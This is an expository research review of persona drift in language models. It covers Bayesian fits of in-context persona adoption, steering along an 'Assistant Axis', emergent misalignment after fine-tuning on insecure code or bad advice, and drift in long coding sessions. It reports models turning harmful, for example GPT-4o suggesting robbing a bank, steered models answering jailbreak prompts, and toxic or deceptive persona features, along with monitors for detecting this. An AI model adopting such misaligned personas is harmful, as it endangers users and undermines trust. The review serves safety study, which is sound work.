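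These are strong results for a formula with four constants, but the test is easier than it appears. Most of the held-out strengths lay between strengths used in the fit. Much of the data also lies on a plateau where the probability is close to 1, which almost any S-shaped curve would match. The crossover correlation is more informative because it depends on the steep part of the curve. The fit was somewhat worse, at 0.87, for traits the model readily adopts, such as an interest in science.

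The formula also holds only over a limited range of steering. With very strong steering, the model's answers fell back to chance, even after many examples of the persona. In another model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

### Steep but continuous

The curve in Bigelow and colleagues' formula is steep but continuous, although they describe the change in behaviour as sudden. In the invented case, no single example raises the probability by more than about 3 percentage points.

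Researchers often plot the number of examples on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same width, and this can make a change look more sudden than it is. In the invented example, the probability rises from 5% to 7% to 12% at 1, 2 and 4 examples, which looks flat on such a chart. It then rises from 24% to 50% to 84% at 8, 16 and 32 examples, which looks like a sudden jump. On an ordinary scale, the same curve climbs at a fairly even rate from the first example to the sixteenth.

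A smooth change can still look like a switch to a user if the curve is steep enough for it to happen within two or three turns. If each example carried three times as much evidence (γ = 3), the probability would rise from 2% to 27% after one example, 56% after two and 88% after four. The larger Llama 3.1 70B behaved more like this, matching the personas after only a few examples.

The data don't rule out real jumps in single conversations either, because each of the 725 values is an average over 100 random selections of examples, and averaging could hide jumps that happen at different points in different selections. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that their formula fits averages better than it fits the raw data. Adding examples to one prompt, one at a time, and measuring the probability after each would test this directly.

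The experiment also leaves out parts of a real conversation. The researchers supplied all the earlier answers, so the model's own replies never entered the prompt and couldn't start a self-reinforcing loop. Every example also pointed to the same persona. According to the formula, answers typical of the Assistant should subtract from the persona's log-odds. Adding such answers after the crossover would test whether the model returns to the Assistant along the same curve or, as the Waluigi argument predicts, doesn't return.

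### Whether steering and text are interchangeable

In the formula, any amount of steering is equivalent to some number of examples. In the invented case, steering with m = 0.5 changes the log-odds as much as going from 9 examples to 16. If that were true in general, researchers could use steering as a quick substitute for a long conversation.

*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution. It studied predictions about coin tosses in nine open models, and separated a model's current prediction from how much new evidence it takes to change that prediction. Someone who has seen one head in two tosses and someone who has seen 20 in 40 both expect heads half the time, but the next toss should influence the first person much more. Li and colleagues steered models to give the prediction that a particular record of tosses would have produced. In the two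 models with 8 billion parameters, 16 new tosses undid the effect of the steering, but a neutral passage of the same length did not. The effect persisted in a model that replaces most of its attention layers with a running memory.

This is probably because a model rereads a record of tosses every time it makes a prediction, but has no such text to reread after steering. The result doesn't contradict the fit by Bigelow and colleagues, who combined steering with a fixed set of examples and measured only the next answer. But it suggests that a persona created by steering could fade sooner than one created by the conversation, even if both give the same answers at first. Coin tosses are very different from personas, so someone would need to repeat the test with characters. A simple version would bring a model to the same probability of a persona by each method, then ask it ordinary questions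 for several turns.

### More than two characters

Bigelow and colleagues consider only two alternatives, the persona and everything else, so their formula can't predict which of several characters will take over. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) extends the approach to several competing hypotheses, each with its own starting log-odds and crossover, but applies it to models that infer the structure of a graph from examples, not to personas.

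In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers on sequences that each came from one of several hidden sources, such as differently loaded dice. Each source had its own vector in the activations. While the source was unclear, the activation was close to a weighted average of these vectors, and the weights roughly matched the probabilities given by Bayes' rule. When they applied the method to Bigelow and colleagues' persona task, the weights in a chat model also followed the evidence as it accumulated.

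This result changes how we should interpret an intermediate projection. If a model gives the Assistant a probability of 60% and a mystic 40%, its activation should lie 40% of the way from the Assistant to the mystic. That position could equally mean that the character is partly mystical or that the model is undecided between two complete characters. If the model is undecided, the projection would decline gradually as evidence for the mystic built up, while each reply would still belong fully to one character or the other. The yes-or-no answers that Bigelow and colleagues measured can't distinguish between these possibilities, for the same reason that Qwen's refusals in half of the samples couldn't.

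Yan and colleagues also found a second mode. When a sequence came from a source outside the training data, the small models could often still learn the source from context, but they represented it in directions nearly at right angles to those of the known sources. If chat models do the same with an unfamiliar character, a projection onto directions built from familiar characters could miss much of the change.

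When steering has more than two possible outcomes, stronger steering can make an outcome more likely at first and then less likely. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out mathematically what should happen as steering gets stronger, and tested the predictions on eleven models. They steered towards 12 concepts, including evil, joy and sycophancy, and asked another model whether each response showed the concept. The share of responses showing the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve, which supports the view that the change is steep but continuous. But the probability of most individual words related to the concept rose and then fell, as a few other words came to dominate.

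The same can happen with characters. Suppose that the Assistant has a fixed score of 0, a human professional has a score of 2m − 3 and a mystic has a score of 4m − 12, where m is now the strength of steering away from the Assistant. Each character's probability is proportional to e raised to its score. These invented values give the following probabilities:

| Steering away | Assistant | Human professional | Mystic |
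|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0 | 95% | 5% | under 1% |
| m = 3 | 5% | 91% | 5% |
| m = 6 | under 1% | 5% | 95% |

The professional overtakes the Assistant at m = 1.5, and the mystic overtakes the professional at m = 4.5. A steady push along one direction therefore produces two fairly quick changes of character.

Real characters are also less independent of each other than those in this example. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the directions for different concepts barely overlap, but *Stories in Space* (2026) reports that steering a model towards sadness also changed how strongly it represented anger. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that at very high steering strengths, a model's output stops depending on the prompt. Output at those strengths is therefore poor evidence about conversations, where only the prompt changes.

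### Steering away from the Assistant

Lu and colleagues ran this kind of steering experiment with the Assistant Axis. Steering backwards along the axis pushes a model away from the Assistant without targeting a particular character.

Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles close to the Assistant's end of the axis, such as researcher, debugger and lawyer. Unsteered models usually still call themselves an AI when playing these roles, so the experiment could test whether steering made them lose that identity. The researchers wrote four system prompts for each role and asked five questions with each prompt, such as "Who are you?" and "Are you role-playing?", for a total of 1,000 combinations. A judge model classified each response as coming from the Assistant, a human character, a nonhuman character with a name like "AccountBot", or a mystical character.

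Steering away from the Assistant increased the share of other characters in all three models, but each model favoured different ones:

- Qwen was the most likely to become human. Told to be a debugger, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience.
- Gemma rarely became human and preferred nonhuman characters.
- Llama was the most likely to leave the Assistant overall, and its new characters were about equally often human and nonhuman.

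With the strongest steering, Llama and Gemma both turned to mystical, poetic prose. When told to be a judge, Gemma described itself as the gavel and the scale of justice. Qwen also became mystical at that strength, but it often still claimed a birthplace or years of experience.

The order resembles the invented example, with ordinary characters first and mystical ones later. However, Lu and colleagues report shares of responses pooled over all 50 roles, so sudden switches could again look like a gradual rise. The judge model's categories also hide some blends. An unsteered Gemma called itself "Judge LawBot" and explained that it was an AI emulating a judge, and the judge model was told to count such a reply as the Assistant. A better test of drift would take one role and one question, raise the steering strength in small steps and sample many replies at each step.

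The mystical end of the axis seems to exist before a model learns to play the Assistant. Lu and colleagues also steered two models that had only been pre-trained, as the models completed sentences such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant's end produced more supportive professionals, such as therapists and consultants, and fewer people with a spiritual or religious purpose. So the characters a model adopts when it stops playing the Assistant probably depend in part on contrasts it learned from its pre-training text.

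The researchers then steered the models towards the Assistant while they answered 1,100 prompts that combined a harmful persona with a question. Without steering, the models gave harmful responses to between 65% and 89% of the prompts. Steering towards the Assistant reduced this share substantially, while steering away increased it only slightly, perhaps because it was already high. The reduction is direct evidence that position on the axis influences behaviour. Activation capping, which keeps the projection above a floor, builds on this result.

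Refusals increased only a little, and only in some models. More often, the steered model still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. For example, when Llama was told to play a violent environmental extremist, it suggested organising boycotts. This looks like a blend, because the answer pursues the character's cause with methods the Assistant would accept.

### Harmful answers one turn later

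In these steering experiments, the researchers set the model's position themselves. Lu and colleagues also tested whether a position reached through a prompt predicts what the model does next. In the first turn, the model received one of the 275 role descriptions and answered one of 10 unrelated questions, which gave 2,750 opening turns spread along the axis. The researchers then paired each opening with each of 440 harmful questions as the second turn, and compared the projection in the first turn with the share of harmful answers in the second.

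The further the first answer was from the Assistant, the more often the second was harmful. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52 depending on the model, so the projection accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variance in harm. Models close to the Assistant very rarely gave harmful answers, but distance alone didn't make a model harmful, as the contrast between the equally distant angel and demon shows.

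We would expect a correlation of about this size if distance from the Assistant only made harm possible. In a simple hypothetical case, half of all roles are near the Assistant and never give harmful answers. The other half are all equally far away. One in three of these distant roles is a villain who answers some fixed share of harmful requests, and the rest answer none. The correlation between distance and harm would then be 0.45, even though distance could not distinguish the villains from the other distant characters.

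The test also doesn't show that distance causes the harm. The role description was still in the prompt when the model received the harmful question, and a description of a demon could both lower the projection in the first turn and encourage harmful answers in the second. Lu and colleagues could partly separate these effects with their existing data, because each role appears with 10 different opening questions. If the demon gave more harmful answers after openings that took it further from the Assistant, the position would matter in addition to the role. The jailbreak experiment is stronger evidence of a causal effect, because only the steering changed and the prompts stayed the same.

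The test also doesn't show how a model moves along the axis. Each role description put the model at its position in a single turn, and the points along the axis are different characters, not stages that one character passed through. So a smooth relationship between distance and harm across 275 roles is not evidence that a model drifting away from the Assistant would become harmful gradually.

### Leaving the Assistant and becoming someone else

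A model's internal features may explain why distance reveals so little about which persona has replaced the Assistant. In the small Gemma model that Danilov and colleagues studied, the two features of "Immersive Simulation Mode" were active for very different characters. Suppressing these features returned the model to the Assistant's way of speaking instead of switching it to another character, and it sounded like the Assistant trying to play the part.

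Other features determined which character the model played, and they mostly appeared in later layers. At the earliest layer studied, the characters were hardly distinct. By the middle layer, the janitor had features for hard work and a gritty tone, while the dog had features for young children and a childlike tone. Leaving the Assistant persona and becoming a particular character therefore seem to be partly separate processes.

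Characters could be close to the Assistant in more than one way. The English teacher most resembled the Assistant in tone and subject matter, but the features for the Assistant's own identity and habits, such as offering help, were strongest in the factory robot. A single measure of distance would have to combine these two kinds of similarity, and the ranking of the characters might depend on how much weight each kind received.

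The effect of a push can also depend on which persona the model has already adopted. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes a direction derived from the Assistant's choices between tasks. Steering along it controlled the choices of all six personas tested, raising the average chance of picking a given task from about 5% to about 95%. On open-ended prompts, however, the same steering seemed to make an evil persona more evil and a contrarian one more contrarian. So steering along a direction learned from the Assistant doesn't necessarily make another persona more like the Assistant.

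Researchers need to measure directions other than the Assistant Axis to identify which persona has taken over. For example, a persona vector for malice should distinguish the demon from the angel even when both have the same projection on the Assistant Axis. Tracking both measurements through one conversation would also show whether a model first moves away from the Assistant and later takes on a harmful character, or does both at once.

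## Fine-tuning experiments and the disputed sudden transition

Steering changes a model's activations but not its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model turns text into activations. Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves, so its effects carry over into new chats until someone trains the model again. For example, a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice may give a malicious answer in the first turn of a new chat, with nothing in the transcript to explain it.

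Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, whereas during a chat the weights stay fixed and only the text carries over from one turn to the next. Training data also push the model in the same direction at every step, while a user may change the subject. A gradual or sudden change during fine-tuning therefore isn't evidence that a model changes the same way within a conversation.

Fine-tuning experiments can help answer the narrower question of whether a model can settle partway between the Assistant and another character. Researchers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training and ask each one the same questions. The user's messages therefore stay the same throughout, which is rarely true in a conversation. If models went straight from the Assistant to a villain between neighbouring checkpoints, intermediate characters would look less plausible in conversations too.

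### Shifts along a persona vector

Researchers can measure a shift in persona by giving a model the same prompts before and after training, then projecting the difference between the average activations onto a persona vector. Anthropic fine-tuned two small open models on data designed to make them evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up. One dataset contained only wrong answers to maths problems, yet training on it produced all three traits.

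The persona vectors also predicted how strongly different training data would change a model. Anthropic estimated how far each chat in a large set of real chats would push a model along a vector, then trained separate models on chats with high estimates, chats with low estimates and randomly selected chats. Compared with models trained on random chats, those trained on the high group showed more of the trait, and those trained on the low group usually showed less. The pattern held even after a language model filtered out chats that openly displayed the trait. So the effect of training is graded, at least on average. But these were separate models measured after training, so the comparison doesn't show whether any one of them changed gradually or suddenly.

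Anthropic also found that steering *towards* a bad trait during training made the model less likely to acquire it. Its explanation is that the steering already produces the shift that training would otherwise produce by changing the weights. By the same reasoning, steering away from a bad trait should make the model more likely to acquire it. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found a case of this in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. When they steered Qwen2.5 7B away from a misalignment direction while training it on bad medical advice, the share of misaligned replies rose from about 24% to about 50%. Steering with random directions of the same size caused no increase.

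The shift also depends on how researchers train the model. Many use low-rank adapters, small additions to the weights that take much less compute to train than the full model. An adapter's rank is the number of independent directions in which it can change a layer. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5 32B on insecure code, once with rank-32 adapters and once by updating all the weights. The adapters moved the activations towards the misalignment direction, and 3.4% of replies were misaligned. Full fine-tuning moved the activations away from it, and 0.3% of replies were misaligned. However, when Drake and Eberstadt measured the direction with a second, independent dataset, both methods moved the chat model away from it, and full fine-tuning moved it further. A small shift along one direction is therefore weak evidence about which persona a model has adopted.

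### The toxic persona feature

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI looked for the cause of emergent misalignment without choosing a trait in advance. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on the incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank.

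They then searched for what had changed inside the models:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's middle layer, which gave 2.1 million features.
2. They ran 44 test questions through the model before and after fine-tuning, and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.
3. They steered the model with each of these and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment, limiting the strength so that at most 10% of replies became incoherent.
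4. They read the texts that activated each of the ten most strongly.

The feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned replies in the style of a comically evil character. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), stronger steering produced more misalignment. Subtracting the feature almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice.

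The toxic persona feature also responded to much smaller amounts of bad data than the behaviour did. Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad examples in a dataset of 6,000. Misalignment appeared at 25% for health advice and 75% for code, but the feature was already substantially more active at 5%, when the misalignment score was still zero. Part of this gap may come from the scoring threshold. Even so, a model can differ internally from the original Assistant while its test results look normal.

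Wang and colleagues reduced the misalignment to almost zero by retraining the model on about 120 examples of secure code, 2% of the number that had caused the misalignment. Retraining on correct health advice, which had nothing to do with code, worked nearly as well and left misalignment at 0.5%. But on a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours were still above their original level after 180 steps, and the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

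This quick recovery suggests that the Assistant was still available and that training had mainly changed which character the model tended to produce, as the persona selection model would predict. Evidence from pre-training is also consistent with this explanation. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted persona vectors from the open model OLMo 3 7B after only 0.22% of its pre-training, and these early vectors still steered the finished chat model. Fine-tuning can therefore draw on characters that the model learned long before. But quick recovery doesn't show that the model jumped between personas, because it could pass smoothly through every intermediate state in 30 training steps.

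### What replaces the Assistant

Fine-tuning seems both to weaken the Assistant and to strengthen other characters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search for features in four open models. Training on harmful data strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and suppressed features for the assistant's identity. Steering with a single feature could make an aligned model give misaligned replies up to 62% of the time, or return a misaligned model almost to normal.

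However, the harmful change must involve something besides distance from the Assistant, which fits the earlier comparison of the angel and the demon. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a misalignment direction that overlaps considerably with the default Assistant direction (cosine similarity 0.565). Removing the misalignment direction from the activations during training prevented misalignment, even when the researchers first took out the part of that direction that overlapped with the Assistant direction.

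The fine-tuned models also don't seem to have moved towards one well-defined villain, and may have moved towards a combination of characters or a new one. Several of Wang and colleagues' ten features concerned sarcasm or satire. Obviously wrong advice tended to activate the sarcastic features, while subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement. Steering with any single feature did not produce the same pattern of bad behaviour as any of the fine-tuned models showed.

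### The claimed transition

The best-known claim that the change is sudden comes from Turner and colleagues in 2025. According to Rao and colleagues, Turner's team produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter and found a sharp transition between an aligned and a misaligned regime. The signs were a spike in the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the training data push on the weights, and an abrupt turn in the adapter's direction.

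Rao and colleagues tried to reproduce this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They took a dataset of risky financial advice and had GPT-4o write a safe answer to each question, giving 6,000 pairs of risky and safe answers. They trained the model in three phases that alternated between risky and safe answers, starting with risky answers in some runs and safe answers in others. They did this with a single rank-1 adapter and, separately, with rank-32 adapters throughout the model. To measure behaviour, they asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each and had a judge model score the 400 replies.

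They saved the adapter every five steps and measured how sharply its path was turning. From each saved position, they drew one arrow to the adapter's position five steps earlier and another to its position five steps later, then took the cosine similarity of the two arrows. Suppose an adapter consists of two numbers and moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (2, 0). The arrows from the middle position are (−1, 0) and (1, 0), which point in opposite directions, so the cosine is −1 and the path is straight. If the adapter instead goes from (1, 0) to (1, 1), it turns at a right angle and the cosine is 0. If it goes back to (0, 0), the cosine is 1.

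In the first phase of the risky–safe–risky run, this measure spiked near step 200. It had no such spike in the second or third phase, although the training changed direction each time. In those phases it rose and fell repeatedly, with larger swings in later phases, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The gradient norm's only clear spike was near step 200, and Rao and colleagues consider it spurious. They found no consistent link between any of these signals and the share of misaligned replies.

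The result weakens the original claim, but less than it first appears to. Rao and colleagues argued that the spike didn't match behaviour by comparing the turning of the rank-1 adapter with misalignment scores from the rank-32 version. These were separate training runs, which could have changed at different steps. The team also scored the rank-1 model's replies, so they could compare the adapter's turning with the same model's behaviour using data they already have.

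The lack of spikes in later phases is also hard to interpret. A new adapter starts with no effect on the model, and training has to find a useful direction for it. By the second phase it already has one, so a sharp turn might happen only once even if the original claim is correct. The single spike could also be a fluke, because Rao and colleagues report no repeat runs with different random seeds. Sampling error is a smaller problem. If 20% of replies were misaligned, the standard error for 400 independent replies would be 2 percentage points, though it would be larger in practice because there were only eight questions.

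Even a well-replicated turn wouldn't show that the model had switched persona. The measure tracks the direction of the adapter's path, but behaviour also depends on the adapter's size and on how the rest of the model responds. An adapter could turn abruptly and then grow in the new direction for hundreds of steps, which would move the model away from the Assistant gradually.

### Response length and fast realignment

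Rao and colleagues' more important finding may be about recovery. At first, their results looked even more dramatic than OpenAI's. Misalignment fell sharply after 40 examples of safe advice, and the model then stayed aligned through another round of risky advice.

They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they rewrote the data so that each safe answer was about as long as its risky counterpart, the apparent rapid realignment largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. They saw similar trends with medical advice.

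Length could have had this effect in two ways. A model can learn to write longer answers from a handful of examples, and longer answers may bring back the careful style of the original Assistant. The judge model might also give longer answers better scores. Training on answers that are both long and risky would help separate these explanations from a real change in values, because if misalignment still fell quickly, the safe content couldn't be the cause.

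This finding doesn't refute OpenAI's fast reversal, which used a different model and mostly different data, but it is a reason to repeat OpenAI's experiment with answers of matched length. Other work also suggests that recovery is less dependable than the GPT-4o result implies. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026), the success of realignment depended on the training methods, and models misaligned by two of the methods occasionally became less safe after realignment.

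### What would count as a transition

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that physicists call a steep change a phase transition only if it becomes sharper as the system grows. For a neural network, growth could mean a larger model, more data or more computing power. The book recommends choosing an order parameter, a single number that is small in one regime and large in the other. Ideally, this number should be different from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, because a jump that appears only in a test score may come from the test itself.

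The adapter's turn is at least separate from the judge's scores, but one model of one size can't show whether the turn gets sharper with scale. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), Arnold and Lörch found in their 2025 order-parameter analysis of fine-tuning that behaviour changed well after the gradient norm peaked. Schreiber and Goldstein add in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that alignment made up only about 3% of the total change in behaviour in that analysis and worsened last, after the changes in style and persona had peaked. If so, the model wrote differently before it became harmful. That sequence is closer to drift than to a single switch, even if one of its stages was abrupt.

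### Following a model through training

Schreiber and Goldstein's own study provides the best evidence for a sharp change in behaviour. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Until step 8 of 40 in one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, alignment stayed close to that of a matched model trained on secure code. It then fell sharply. By step 8, the model had already learned 93% of the coding task. The chart shows the judge's average score for replies on a scale from 0 to 10, so a pass/fail cutoff can't have created the drop.

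But each of these steps used 128 examples and the checkpoints were several steps apart, so a change between neighbouring checkpoints could have taken hundreds of examples. The late onset also depends partly on the significance test. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a checkpoint as safe if its difference from the secure-code model wasn't statistically significant, so a small early decline could have gone unnoticed. When trained on bad medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned, and much earlier in training.

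More frequent testing shows that different traits change at different times. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical data and tested it every two steps. Its tendency to make things up rose from step 2. Its score for evil began to rise only at steps 14 to 16, and did so more gradually. By step 20, that score had reached 31 out of 100 on mildly bad data and 47 on strongly bad data. With bad maths data, the model made things up but its score for evil stayed near zero. A complete switch to an evil persona should have changed both traits together.

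Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tracked activations as well as behaviour. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Every 10 training steps, they projected each model's average activation for 115 neutral prompts onto seven trait directions, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. The projections moved over roughly 60 steps when they trained adapters, but when they updated all the weights, most of the movement was over by the first checkpoint at step 10. Checkpoints after every step might have shown that this apparent jump was gradual.

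They also trained a small program to predict the misalignment rate from the seven projections. In 24 runs that became misaligned, the predicted rate crossed the danger level of 6% at the same checkpoint as the measured rate in 16 runs, earlier in four and later in four. This suggests that activations and behaviour changed at about the same time. However, the program was trained to estimate the current rate, so close agreement is expected if it works well. The projections could still have started moving well before any misaligned reply appeared.

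How far the projections moved was a poor predictor of harm. Nghiem and colleagues trained each model on dangerous advice about extreme sports and, separately, on safe answers to the same questions. In Llama, the safe data moved the projections 72% as far as the dangerous data did, yet almost none of the replies from the model trained on safe data were misaligned. They also tested an "evil" persona vector of the kind Anthropic developed, which missed 3.7% of dangerous checkpoints but wrongly flagged 25.5% of safe ones. Using all seven projections reduced these errors to about 2% each, so the combination of traits mattered more than distance along any one direction.

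Comparisons between finished runs also suggest a graded relation. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) plotted misalignment against training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training answers. In most cases, misalignment rose with the logarithm of the fall in loss, with no obvious threshold. Like Anthropic's comparison of datasets, this plot compares the end points of different runs, so misalignment could still have jumped suddenly within a single run.

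### Good and bad replies from one model

A fine-tuned model can change gradually on average even if each of its replies clearly belongs to one character. Drake and Eberstadt note that in the original experiment on insecure code, only about 20% of GPT-4o's replies to the test questions were misaligned. This could be a mixture, in which the Assistant writes most replies and a villain writes the rest, or a blend, in which one slightly malicious character writes them all and its worst replies fall below the judge's pass mark.

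Questionnaires provide some evidence of a mixture. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente asked models to play 100 personas and rate moral statements from 0 to 5, repeating each question ten times. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. After the insecure-code training, it sometimes gave nearly opposite answers to the same question in the same persona, rather than consistently choosing one in the middle. The highest and lowest of its ten answers were at least four points apart in 109 of 3,000 combinations of persona and question, compared with two after training on secure code and none before fine-tuning.

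But these extreme reversals occurred in under 4% of the combinations, and the model was playing assigned characters instead of answering as itself. Costa and Vicente interpret the results as damage to the model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. On that reading, the answers alternate because the model is maintaining one character poorly, not because it is switching between two intact ones.

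A more direct test would sample several hundred replies to one prompt from a checkpoint in the middle of training, when perhaps a fifth of replies are misaligned, and check whether their projections form one cluster or two. Nghiem and colleagues averaged activations over all their prompts and measured them before the model had written anything, so their projections can't distinguish a model that is slightly malicious in every reply from one that is about to adopt one of two characters.

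## Behaviour in long coding sessions, companion chats and a documented delusional spiral

Lu and colleagues simulated conversations of at most 15 turns. A programmer may send a coding assistant more than a thousand messages on one project, and some people talk to a chatbot for hours a day over several weeks. Most studies of such long use involve closed models, so they record what the models write but not their activations.

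### Questioning copies of a coding session

*ContextEcho*, first released in May 2026 and later expanded, draws on 57 sessions that 29 people donated from their own work with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. In both tools, a model reads files, runs commands and edits code, often taking many steps for each message from the user. The researchers tested 23 models on one representative session, which had 1,242 user turns and 9,643 steps. (A step is one message from either side.)

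Because asking a question mid-session could change everything after it, the researchers copied the transcript at 12 points, added a question to each copy, and discarded the copy after the model replied. Their main results come from five questions, such as what the model's favourite programming language is and whether it ever gets tired of helping with bugs. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 3. A reply scored 3 if it said the model has no personal preferences, as a cautious assistant would, and 0 if it simply named a favourite.

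A long text might change a model's answers regardless of its content. To control for this, the researchers asked the same questions after meaningless filler, similar to "lorem ipsum", with the same length and turn structure as the real session. The gap is the average score after the filler minus the average score after the real session.

For 17 of the 23 models, the gap was at least 0.30. It was 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.00 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which the researchers tested at only one point. Cohere's small Command R7B had a slight gap in the opposite direction, at −0.15. There was essentially no gap on factual questions, such as what the capital of France is.

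These departures are limited, since an assistant can say it likes Python and still do its job. In six models that showed the effect, the average gap was 0.61 on the five coding questions but only 0.09 on questions such as "Who are you?" The models still identified themselves correctly, but the way they talked about themselves changed.

The scoring also assumes that a model's default is to disclaim preferences, which isn't true of every model. Claude Opus 4.1 had a gap of −0.05, but it scored only 0.88 after the filler and so had little room to fall. Llama 3.3 70B is a better example of a stable model, because it had a gap of −0.03 and scored above 2.6 both times.

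A test that needs no judge supports this reading of Opus 4.1. The researchers asked for a single command with no introduction or formatting. Opus 4.1 broke these rules 17.5 percentage points more often after the real session than after the filler, and its typical reply was almost eight times as long. Haiku 4.5 broke them 53 points more often after the real session.

### A gap that is there from the start

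The researchers tested four Claude models at eight early points in the same session to find out when the gap appears. The table shows the gap at seven of those points. Most of these values have a margin of error of about ±0.4.

| Step | 1 | 5 | 25 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
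| Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.08 | 0.80 |
| Opus 4.1 | 0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.24 | 0.12 | 0.12 | −0.12 |

Slow drift would widen the gap throughout the session, and a late switch would leave it near zero for a long time and then make it jump. Sonnet 4.5 showed neither pattern. It answered differently after a real request than after filler, and the gap was already 0.68 when the copy contained a single message, with no earlier conversation in which the model could have drifted.

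Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 did change during the session, but only near the beginning. Sonnet 4.6's gap rose from 0.04 at step 5 to 0.68 at step 25, then stayed roughly level. There were no measurements between those two steps, so the rise could have been a sudden jump or a fast drift. This pattern resembles the toy model described earlier in which the user's messages set a single resting point.

Some replies fall between the cautious register and the personal one, though the two here are only examples. When asked about its favourite language at step 1,300, Sonnet 4.5 denied having personal preferences and then said that Python "fascinates me", which scored a 2. At step 100, it had chosen Python "for very pragmatic reasons", which scored a 1.

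However, the design could have hidden slow growth. In most of the tests, each copy contained a fixed window of about 30,000 characters, so a copy from step 8,800 held no more text than one from step 1,300. When the researchers repeated the test with complete transcripts, the gap changed by only 0.01 between the start and the end, but the uncertainty ranged from −0.17 to +0.18. The average gap across all 57 sessions was only 0.17 for Claude Sonnet 5, the model they used most, so the data are consistent with growth large enough to double it.

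Sonnet 5's average gap ranged from −0.12 to 0.17 across five judge models, so even its sign depended on the judge. The judges agreed more on which models changed most. Qwen3-32B, scored by a different judge, showed a gap in all 57 sessions. Newer models vary just as widely. In tests on ten sessions in September 2026, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

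### When the tool summarises the session

When a transcript gets too long, a coding tool replaces the older parts with a summary, a step called compaction. If a model's departure from the Assistant persona depended on a long build-up of text, compaction should bring it back towards that persona.

Across 169 compactions, the average gap changed by −0.03, and *ContextEcho* concludes that compaction neither resets the gap nor widens it. This rules out a full reset on average, but a partial one is still possible because the uncertainty range extends to a fall of 0.07, almost half of Sonnet 5's average gap.

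In the representative session, the researchers took each "after" copy 100 steps after the compaction. Sonnet 4.6 developed its full gap within 25 steps at the start of that session, so it could have returned to its default register at every compaction and left it again before the measurement. Testing the first few steps after a compaction would show whether it did.

### Any coding session has much the same effect

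The researchers also shuffled the pieces of a real session or replaced the session with an unrelated one. Scores stayed within about 0.02 of the original scores. So the change didn't depend on a particular event, such as an argument with the user, or on the order of events.

The shuffled sessions alone don't rule out a slow accumulation of evidence. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, for example, shuffling the same examples leaves the log-odds unchanged. But accumulation should make the gap keep growing, and the gap instead appeared early and then levelled off. More likely, the model quickly recognises the kind of text it is in, a working session with a talkative coding assistant, and answers accordingly, so further text of the same kind adds little information.

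The size of the measured change depends on the control. The gap was 0.68 compared with a chat that had no earlier text, but only 0.20 compared with one that had filler. Most of the difference between a fresh chat and a long session therefore seems to appear with any long text, even if it is meaningless.

All 23 models also read the same Claude Code session, so for most of them the assistant's lines came from another company's model. If GPT-5 names a favourite language after reading thousands of words from Claude, it may be imitating Claude's voice. Claude Code sessions moved Sonnet 5 about twice as far as Codex sessions did, which fits this explanation, but that could also be because people use the two tools for different work.

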